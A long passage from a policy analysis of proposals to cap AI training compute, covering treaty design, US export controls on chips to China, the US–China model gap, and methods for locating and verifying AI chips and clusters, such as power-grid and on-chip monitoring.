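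Since the figures are guesses, it matters how easily officials can change them. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. The body would also test models from the middle band to see whether developers were getting more capability from the same compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues similarly propose that regulators run a broad set of capability tests and adjust their proposed cap when a model matches earlier performance with less compute. Such tests suit this purpose because they only have to track general progress, not identify every danger in advance.

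### Harmless work and lost benefits

Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in one building, are enough to form a cluster that needs monitoring. A university department or a hospital could easily own that many, and the hardware rule applies regardless of how they use them. The proposal would let owners continue permitted work after moving the chips to a monitored site, and runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval anywhere. This answers most of the objection for ordinary users, but it is less convincing for a laboratory with confidential patient data, which would have to trust the new site and its inspectors.

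The rules could also reach well beyond frontier AI. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, and say that a final version should clearly exclude things like spellcheckers. Intelligence agencies and armed forces also own large computers and would not want foreign inspectors near them. The agreement allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, though Scher and colleagues recognise that other members might think this unfair. Lighter checks could also make these sites the best places to hide a secret project.

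Scher and colleagues list the following costs of their plan:

- The world would go without some beneficial AI capabilities.
- Governments could misuse some of the new powers for authoritarian ends.
- The United States would give up its technological lead in AI.
- Inspections could leak sensitive information.
- Industry and financial markets would lose money.

The benefits lost to a halt in AI development could be very large. People could keep using existing models, and exceptions would allow some new ones for medicine and other specific purposes, but general-purpose AI would stay roughly where it was, possibly for decades. The halt is meant to last until researchers have spent years solving control problems and agree on which methods work.

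Some people who share the fears of Scher and colleagues would rather continue development slowly, under supervision, and use stronger AI systems to help make later ones safe. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now. But they doubt that early systems could solve the hardest problems quickly, and they think more capable ones might not be trustworthy. The two sides disagree about how hard AI is to control, and the answer would determine how long a cap should last and whether it should be set above or below today's frontier.

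### Power for the supervisors

The website's draft gave most decisions to a council of 15 countries, which voted by majority. Scher and colleagues replaced it with a council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Each can veto any decision of the technical body. They argue that no agreement could work without these two countries, and that neither would trust an international agency to check on the other.

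Under this change, a surprise visit to a suspected site requires the whole council to agree, so China and the United States could each block visits to sites on their own territory. Each would have to rely on its own spies and satellites to detect secret projects in the other. If one of them found such a project, it could respond without the council's permission with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. Between the two powers, the agreement is therefore a system of deterrence with a good deal of shared information.

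Other countries would have no vote on the limits and could not keep a large cluster unsupervised. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even after it left, others could attack its AI facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. The agreement requires such attacks to be proportionate and bars using them as a pretext for seizing territory, but the council would usually review them only afterwards, and a single member could block a finding of fault.

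The authors respond to concerns about authoritarian rule by arguing that carrying on as now is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a fair point against someone who expects AI to be controllable, but it fits less well with the authors' own belief that a superintelligence built soon would obey nobody. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict sensitive research, and they suggest narrow powers and transparency as domestic safeguards. Each government would decide whether to adopt these safeguards.

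### Political will and Barnett's closing window

Scher and colleagues wrote in mid-2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, so they propose approaching one in stages. The two governments could start with a joint declaration and research on verification, then exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other of large training runs. Binding limits would come later. Barnett adds that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust.

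It is possible that governments will want to stop only when they no longer can. Barnett's paper is about this danger. He describes 15 developments that would make restraint harder and rates how easily governments could reverse each one:

| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI and heavier use of inference; the creation of a dangerous model; its release; the release of AI that can survive without human help |
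| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production; training across scattered sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

He finds no clear point at which it becomes too late, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before it is trained. So he recommends acting early, with measures that cost relatively little and leave later governments free to choose. He says the government should find out where the chips are, require new ones to report their location, and keep chip manufacturing concentrated. It should also fund better monitoring technology, make companies disclose what their models can do, and begin talks between the United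 States and China.

A government could accept most of these modest requests without believing that AI threatens human survival. They would also help a country that only wanted to slow AI down or enforce safety standards, since it would need to know who was training what. But they mainly protect against problems in the middle row of the table, and none of them slows the improvement of algorithms, which Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse. Because of that improvement, a government that followed all his advice for ten years could have an excellent register of chips and still find that its limit no longer restrained anyone.

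He wants governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing power from large cloud companies. Inspectors would then have fewer sites to watch, but newcomers would depend even more on companies that compete with them, a drawback he doesn't discuss.

Barnett also warns that states that expect a ban may stockpile chips before it begins. Long public negotiations over a limit of 16 would give them a motive and time to do so. A government seriously considering such a limit therefore has good reason to start tracking chips well before it proposes one.

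## Limits on chips by country: what export controls show

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022 through export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods abroad. No country has yet capped the size of clusters, so these controls are the closest thing to a real test of whether a shortage of chips changes who can build leading models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls, and in 2025 it came close to rationing chips for most of the world.

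### An allowance for each country

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three tiers. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, eighteen close allies could buy unlimited chips. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused. All other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Yemen, could buy a limited number.

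The rule expressed the allowance in total processing performance (TPP), the measure on which an H100 has a score of 15,840. Each middle-tier country could import about 790 million TPP through 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 = about 49,900 H100-equivalents

A country that used up its allowance in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more. Purchases of up to 1,699 H100-equivalents needed no licence and didn't count towards the country's allowance. A company based in a middle-tier country could also apply for its own allowance, rising to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, if it met strict security requirements and cut its supply ties to China.

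According to CSIS, the aim was to keep these countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule set at 10^26 FLOP. The basic allowance alone wouldn't have done that, because 49,901 H100s in one cluster, running at 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 59 days. The rule relied on other provisions to confine frontier training to the top tier.

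Because the allowance was set in TPP, it would have permitted the same total computing power as chips got faster. CSIS argues that it would have become more restrictive, since 50,000 H100s are equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 13,000 GB300s, but the numbers are smaller only because each newer chip is more powerful. The country would have fallen behind only relative to developers elsewhere, who could keep buying chips.

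The allowances were never tested in practice. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind most of it until 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The evidence about chip scarcity therefore has to come from China.

### H200 sales and the November 2026 rule

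The United States loosened its export controls on China on 13 January 2026, when BIS replaced its presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 there with a case-by-case review. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has more memory. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) estimates that it is six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip that Chinese companies could legally buy.

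The new policy also capped shipments to China at half of equivalent shipments to American users, a limit that some researchers thought would allow just under a million H200s. The chips had to pass through an American testing laboratory so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved exports to China of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had requested. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) takes these figures from a congressional committee. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. If Tencent's chips were all H200s, they could perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, as much as was used to train Grok 4.

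Few of these chips seem to have arrived. The committee's records are labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

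Part of the reason was that Beijing also restricted imports. Tang and Tran describe reports that Chinese regulators approved them selectively and sometimes made companies buy domestic chips as well. For much of 2026, the Chinese limit was probably tighter than the American one.

US policy was also inconsistent. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Then in November BIS released a rule that tightened the controls. BIS stressed in its press release (BIS, 2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

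The November rule deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 = about 758 H100-equivalents

Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company.

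Of all the export rules, this one comes closest to a cluster limit. It counts data centres together if they are networked to share work as a unified whole, so it covers two buildings joined by a fast cable. But a Chinese company might still rent 700 chips at each of twenty unconnected sites. Tang and Tran's working group had anticipated this problem in February, noting that if a developer could split a job across ten clusters, regulators might have to set the threshold ten times lower and would then be monitoring many harmless customers.

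The table converts these limits into training time, assuming that the buyer puts all the chips in one cluster and runs them at 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Limit | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Framework: allowance for one country | 49,901 | 59 days |
| Diffusion Framework: purchases without a licence | 1,699 | 4.7 years |
| 2026 licences: chips approved for Tencent | 150,000, if all H200s | 20 days |
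| November 2026 rule: chips rented to Chinese companies | 758 | 10.6 years |

Even 758 chips are enough to train a capable model. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, repeating the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3 on that many chips would take about five months.

### How many chips Chinese developers have

About 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold worldwide since 2022 has gone to China and 72 per cent to the United States, according to Epoch AI data in Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Stanford HAI counted 17.1 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so those shares would give China about 1.7 million and the United States 12.3 million.

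Rented chips add a good deal to China's total. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article based on a South China Morning Post report, puts China's computing power from foreign clouds at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. It gives a forecast, made before the November rule, of 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

That adds up to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents for all Chinese developers, cloud companies and advertisers combined. OpenAI alone used an estimated 1.74 million at the end of 2025. The Chinese total is very rough, because its parts come from different dates and world capacity is growing fast, but China would need several times that many chips to match the United States.

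### The gap in months

With this much less computing power, Chinese developers have stayed a few months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with public proprietary models by finding when a proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368.

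When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. On this measure, a follower's lag grows by a day each day until it releases a better model, so a comparison on release day shows the lag at its smallest. Raschka also counts only public models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier privately.

Epoch AI's figures are mostly larger:

| Comparison | Lag |
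|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro behind the best public models, at release (Raschka) | 64 days |
| The same, on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, average for early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Best open-weight model on cybersecurity, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese models behind American ones, average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |

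The cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and is for GLM-5.3, a model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. A model with a lag of that length can still do harm. In an Epoch AI experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 used published security fixes to work out how to attack six recent versions of Firefox, without human help and for about $1,000 each.

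Whether the gap has narrowed depends on the measure. By Raschka's method, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. But Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found the average lag of open models had grown slightly, from three months in Epoch AI's previous study. Stanford HAI says the gap between the two countries has "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026 (Business Today, 2026), but a small lead in points can still take months to close.

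Stanford HAI says the United States and China have traded the lead since early 2025, whereas Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The two organizations score models differently, and only Stanford's account includes DeepSeek-R1's brief tie for first place in February 2025. Still, both put Chinese models much closer to the frontier than China's share of the world's chips would suggest.

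### How they kept up

DeepSeek, the usual evidence for efficient methods, pre-trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, whose slower links met the export rules of the time. V3 took less than a sixth of the estimated compute for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. Barnett cites a threefold yearly saving from better methods, which would come to about sevenfold over that period, so V3's saving is roughly what that trend would predict.

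The comparison with GPT-4o is more impressive. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, which was only seven months older and used an estimated 11 times as much compute. The trend predicts only about a twofold saving over that time. But much of the difference could be error, because Epoch AI inferred GPT-4o's compute from the model's benchmark scores.

Slow links between chips gave DeepSeek a reason to write code that kept its chips busy while they exchanged data. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers could use them too, on far more chips. This weakens the argument, which some people make, that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to economise. Efficiency explains how a developer with few chips can build a good model, but it doesn't easily explain how that developer catches up. CSIS also pointed out in 2025 that, even after DeepSeek,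 China was short of computing power for running models at scale.

Rented and smuggled chips are a simpler explanation. Tang and Tran describe cloud services as the easiest option for companies that can't import chips, and say Chinese customers hide behind intermediaries. CSIS cites a projection that ByteDance would lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. Colossus needed about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so that capacity could run about 400,000 H100s if all of it powered accelerators, which is unlikely. Smuggled chips are harder to estimate because sales records don't show where they end up.

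Domestic chips can't account for much of the catching up so far. Tang and Tran cite a forecast that Chinese factories would make fewer than half a million chips comparable to the H200 in 2026. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. China has the electricity, but its chips get much less computation out of it. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China, has up to 286 megawatts for AI, nearly as much power as Colossus used in March 2025. But it has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

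The American government prefers a fourth explanation, distillation. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

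In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The second view fits the evidence better. Distillation would explain why Chinese models follow American ones so closely and rarely pass them, since a developer can't copy a model's answers before it can use the model. But distillation doesn't replace a large training run. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Fable 5.1, so if Moonshot distilled Fable 5.1, it had about two months to collect the outputs and train on them. It must already have had a strong model of its own and the chips to improve it.

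### The missing comparison

Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without the controls. Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries starts in 2023, after the controls began, so it has no earlier period for reference. Without the controls, Chinese developers might now be level or ahead, or they might still be a few months behind because American laboratories had a head start.

Amazon, an American company that faces no export controls, is a partial comparison. It is one of the five largest owners of AI computing power, but Raschka found that its open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi. Although Amazon may not have put its best effort into Ergo, the result fits the view that chips are necessary but not sufficient for a leading model.

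Leaks and rule changes also make the results hard to interpret. Chinese companies could buy the H800 until October 2023, then only weaker chips, and from 2026 a limited number of H200s. They could rent better chips abroad throughout. A small gap under these controls could mean that chips matter less than supporters of limits assume, or that Chinese companies got enough of them.

A stricter test of export controls may have begun in November 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says that Chinese progress has depended on smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models, and that Washington and the American laboratories moved that month to cut off all three. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that the gap between American and Chinese models could grow to nine months. It will be hard to tell which restriction was responsible if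 that happens, because all of them tightened together. If the gap doesn't grow, licensed H200s may be the reason.

Export controls let the leading companies keep advancing, so restricted companies always have better models to distil and newer methods to read about. A worldwide cap on training would leave them no better models to distil. It would also need the cooperation of the Chinese government, which currently has every reason to help its companies get around American rules.

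The controls also don't limit the size of a cluster. A Chinese company may put all its chips in one building, and China has well over a million chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which is few by frontier standards but 128 times the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. At the same speed per chip, 16 H800s would have needed 19 years to pre-train V3.

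## Finding and counting the chips

To enforce a cluster limit, an authority has to find the chips, establish that none remain hidden, and check what the known ones are doing. Each task needs different evidence, though people often treat all three as a single problem called verification. A satellite image can show that a data centre exists, but it can't rule out others elsewhere or show whether the known chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

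Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international agreements and asked which would still work as the permitted cluster size shrank. They expect that the search for hidden chips would fail first, but that governments could track new chips and monitor known ones even under a low limit.

### Records and declarations

Chip makers' records are the best place to start, because so few companies make the chips. The notes to the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website recommend tracking memory and processors through packaging, testing and server assembly. Inspectors could recognise an AI chip by its large memory and its circuits for multiplying matrices, so they could ignore the phone chips that the same factories produce. If monitoring failed, governments could halt all production of AI chips, but they would also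 lose the chips' other uses.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips that owners declare. This works for sites of any size because it counts chips rather than buildings, but it shows only how many chips are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using mostly public information, traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners.

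Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined search would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. In the extreme case that these were all H100s in one cluster, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about three days. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had traced only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings, though it was looking only for large sites.

Sales records can also list the wrong customer, even when they count the chips correctly. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* repeats an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

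The treaty would require owners to register their clusters, which would reveal most existing chips. The notes on the If Anyone Builds It website suggest checking the register against distributors' sales and interviewing technicians who know how to build data centres. The authority could then focus on the difference between the number of chips registered and the makers' totals.

### Smuggled chips

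Much of that gap would come from smuggling. An AI chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is very uncertain because it is extrapolated from the schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered.

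American investigators rely on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to foreign buyers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes statistical tests on customs data that can identify countries through which chips are being diverted. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in shipments they thought smugglers might divert. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office.

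Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher Tavenner interviewed, says that enforcement can't stop all smuggling and that it aims to disrupt the large rings. That may be enough for export controls, which can slow a rival even if some chips get through. It is far from enough for a cluster limit, since 450,000 chips would fill about 28,000 clusters of 16.

Barnett thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold, some of which no longer appear in any formal records. If China joined a treaty, its government could order the owners of smuggled chips to register them, and could search for the rest with powers that American investigators lack. The US government would then have to decide whether to believe what China reported.

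### What satellites can see

MIRI's rough scale for the difficulty of finding a site matches the physical evidence that Koopmanschap and Barten collected:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power, before cooling | MIRI's judgement | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Easy to find | A very large site, often already public |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Probably easy | Big cooling towers beside a small building |
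| 1,000 | 1 MW | Unclear | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Difficult below this size | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Cooling equipment is the main clue. A site with 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers usually used for much bigger buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searching satellite images for data centres recognised every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. They admit that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

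Infrared images can reveal a data centre by its heat, though many factories are hot too. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from better angles, but they need permission to fly over the site, and their pictures still show only the outside.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide chips. Koopmanschap and Barten say governments couldn't rule out secret sites of 10,000 chips, or even 100,000, although a site that large would be hard to conceal.

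### The power-grid study

Koopmanschap and Barten expected electricity records to fail to reveal small sites as well, because a site with 100 chips uses about as much power as an ordinary mid-sized business. Parshall (2026) is more optimistic in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. He studied when customers on the American grid use power, as well as how much.

Parshall starts with the largest cluster that the MIRI treaty would leave unregistered. Sixteen H100s and their servers draw about 16 kilowatts, and cooling brings the total to about 26. That is as much as 20 households use, so he rules out private homes. A business could use that much, but most businesses close at night. Their average load is about half their peak, while a cluster that trains around the clock stays near its peak. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a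 load that steady, so a cluster with its own meter would stand out. The owner could switch it off for half of each day, but would then need twice as many chips to do the same amount of computing.

Utilities have found loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at about 4,000 sites, each using an estimated 20 to 40 kilowatts. The power company, BC Hydro, compared the electricity entering each part of its grid with the total on customers' meters there, and reduced the theft by more than 80 per cent. This method worked because the growers weren't paying for the electricity. If a cluster's owner pays the bill, the totals match, and the utility has to notice the steady load instead.

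A cluster behind the meter of a larger business is much harder to find. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts in the United States for 16 chips. The meters can't show which of them is hiding something, so inspectors would have to visit hosts at random. He calculated how many visits would give them a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one cluster within two years, if someone had split a secret training run among many such sites:

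| Size of the secret run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, and inspectors have to find only one. If small clusters can also hide behind much larger hosts, a less favourable assumption, the numbers rise to about 40,000, 6,700 and 800. For comparison, American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year.

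The trend is a problem for the treaty's own cap of 10^24 FLOP. On Parshall's assumptions, a run of that size needs only one or two sites. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single site, inspectors would have to visit 95 per cent of the hosts, or about 112,000 a year. Random inspections could expose a large secret programme, but they couldn't enforce a cap that low.

The figures in the table also depend on the assumption that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the cluster. Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own power off the grid and assumes that the government can trust the meters.

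Informants, like random inspections, are more likely to expose a large network than a single small site. A network of 131 sites needs 131 willing hosts, at least one or two full-time technicians, and electricians who don't ask questions. Any of them might report it, especially for a reward. A single site with 16 chips needs about one repair visit a year, and perhaps only the owner knows what it is for.

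### Checks built into the chips

If chips could report on themselves, the size of the building wouldn't matter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, reviews 20 hardware-related mechanisms from the policy and engineering literature and rates how close each is to use. Where sources disagreed, it adopts the more cautious rating. Some mechanisms have versions at different stages. The main results are:

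| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records; rough power monitoring; analysis of customs data; physical inspection |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | A register of chips; location checks by software; identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations inside the chip; cryptographic proof of what a chip trained; off-switches |
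| Speculative | Chips that start a large training run only if several governments approve; built-in limits on links between chips |

The mechanisms a treaty most needs are mostly in the lower half of the table. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the on-chip mechanisms, and wide deployment would take another 4 years. The notes on the If Anyone Builds It website suggest that governments could modify existing chips in one or two years if they were already tracking them. Experts disagree about whether such mechanisms can work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility.

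Location checks are the closest to being ready for use. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in mainland China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. H100s already have a secure component that could sign the replies.

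Feldgoise and his colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared several ways to check a chip's location. Only physical inspections and timed messages met their standards for security, accuracy and repeated use. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed messages did. But timed messages can only place a chip in a region, so they can show that a chip has left Malaysia but not that 17 chips share a basement in Ohio. They can't locate a chip that stays offline, though its failure to respond may be a reason to investigate.

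The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location checks on exported AI chips. In July 2026 senators expected to add it to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. An industry association that includes Nvidia had called the requirement "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could meet it (summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible*, 2026). Congress was still considering the Act in November.

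Counting a chip's operations would be more useful for a cap on training. H100s have counters for this, but Nvidia made them for debugging, and an owner could interfere with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that better counters needn't be impossible to break, as long as tampering leaves signs that an inspector could later find. A state with a specialised laboratory could alter individual chips, but altering thousands would be impractical. A backdoor added at the factory would be a more serious problem, because it could affect a whole production run.

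### Telling training from inference

Once inspectors know where a cluster is, they still have to learn what it is doing. Power meters may help with this too, because power use rises and falls regularly during training. The chips use a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, and they repeat this cycle about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle, because users' requests arrive at irregular times.

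*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that tracks the beat in a datacentre's power use even when it drifts. The program needs only two readings a second, from a meter outside the owner's control. In tests on simulated data, when the owner did not try to hide the training, it recognised at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, a site doing no training would set off about three false alarms a day, so the paper also presents a test that combines a whole day's readings and is intended to have a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

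The researchers tried eight ways to disguise training. The most effective was to vary the amount of work between exchanges, which hid up to 73 per cent of the five-minute samples. The day-long test still detected 87 per cent of these runs. In a small experiment on a real chip, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93 per cent more compute.

These results are encouraging, but nobody has tried the method on a real data centre. Some legitimate work has a similar rhythm, such as running a model on a large batch of documents. An owner could also smooth the load with batteries, and inspectors would then need another meter between the batteries and the chips. If the rules allow some training, the rhythm alone doesn't show whether a run is within the limit.

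Proving that chips are used only for inference is harder still. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three possible safeguards, including wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. Its author would want at least one to work to a very high standard but knows of no prototype that does.

An article in AI Frontiers favors a low-tech approach in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, with access to the buildings, code, staff messages and records of every computing job. This would expose trade secrets, but the article argues that spies can already steal most of them. If nothing else satisfied a rival, Barnett notes, a state could switch off its chips and let foreign inspectors confirm it, though it would lose the services those chips provide.

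### Proving that nothing is hidden

A government can prove that it has a data centre by showing it to inspectors, but it has no comparable way to prove that it doesn't have another. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists this imbalance among the main difficulties for any agreement. Barnett points out that even a state that had found and registered all its chips would have to convince its rivals that it had done so.

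Military sites make this worse because armed forces would resist foreign inspectors. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests tamper-detecting power meters, which reveal little about the work being done, and neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard together. These would help with sites that a state admits to having. In a discussion of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that inspectors would never see classified sites. The reply was that governments should track chips closely enough to keep them from reaching secret sites.

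That answer is persuasive for chips that haven't been made yet, but less so for existing stocks, which a state could enlarge before it signs. Power grid data is less useful for finding a site hidden by a government than one hidden by a private company, because a government could falsify its own meter readings.

Since certainty isn't available, states might settle for deterrence. Parshall uses a standard rule from the theory of inspections, by which a rational actor cheats only if:

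P(caught) < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the gain and the penalty are equal, a 50 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. A 95 per cent chance deters anyone whose gain from success is less than 19 times the penalty. A government that expected superintelligence to settle its rivalry with another great power might put the gain at more than 19 times the penalty.

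## Whether frontier training needs one large cluster

A limit on cluster size restrains large training runs only if developers can't split a run across many smaller clusters. Until recently, splitting a run was very hard because the chips had to exchange too much data. Faster cables and training methods that exchange less data have both made this easier.

### Why ordinary training favours one site

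In the usual method, data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of text. It uses that text to calculate a gradient, a list of numbers, one per parameter, that give the direction and size of the next adjustment. The groups average their gradients, and every copy makes the same adjustment before the next step begins. The copies therefore stay identical, and the result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch.

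At every training step, the chips must exchange the gradient, which contains one number for each of the model's parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 235,000 steps to train. Over a typical home connection, uploading at 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years. Links inside a data centre are thousands of times faster than a home connection.

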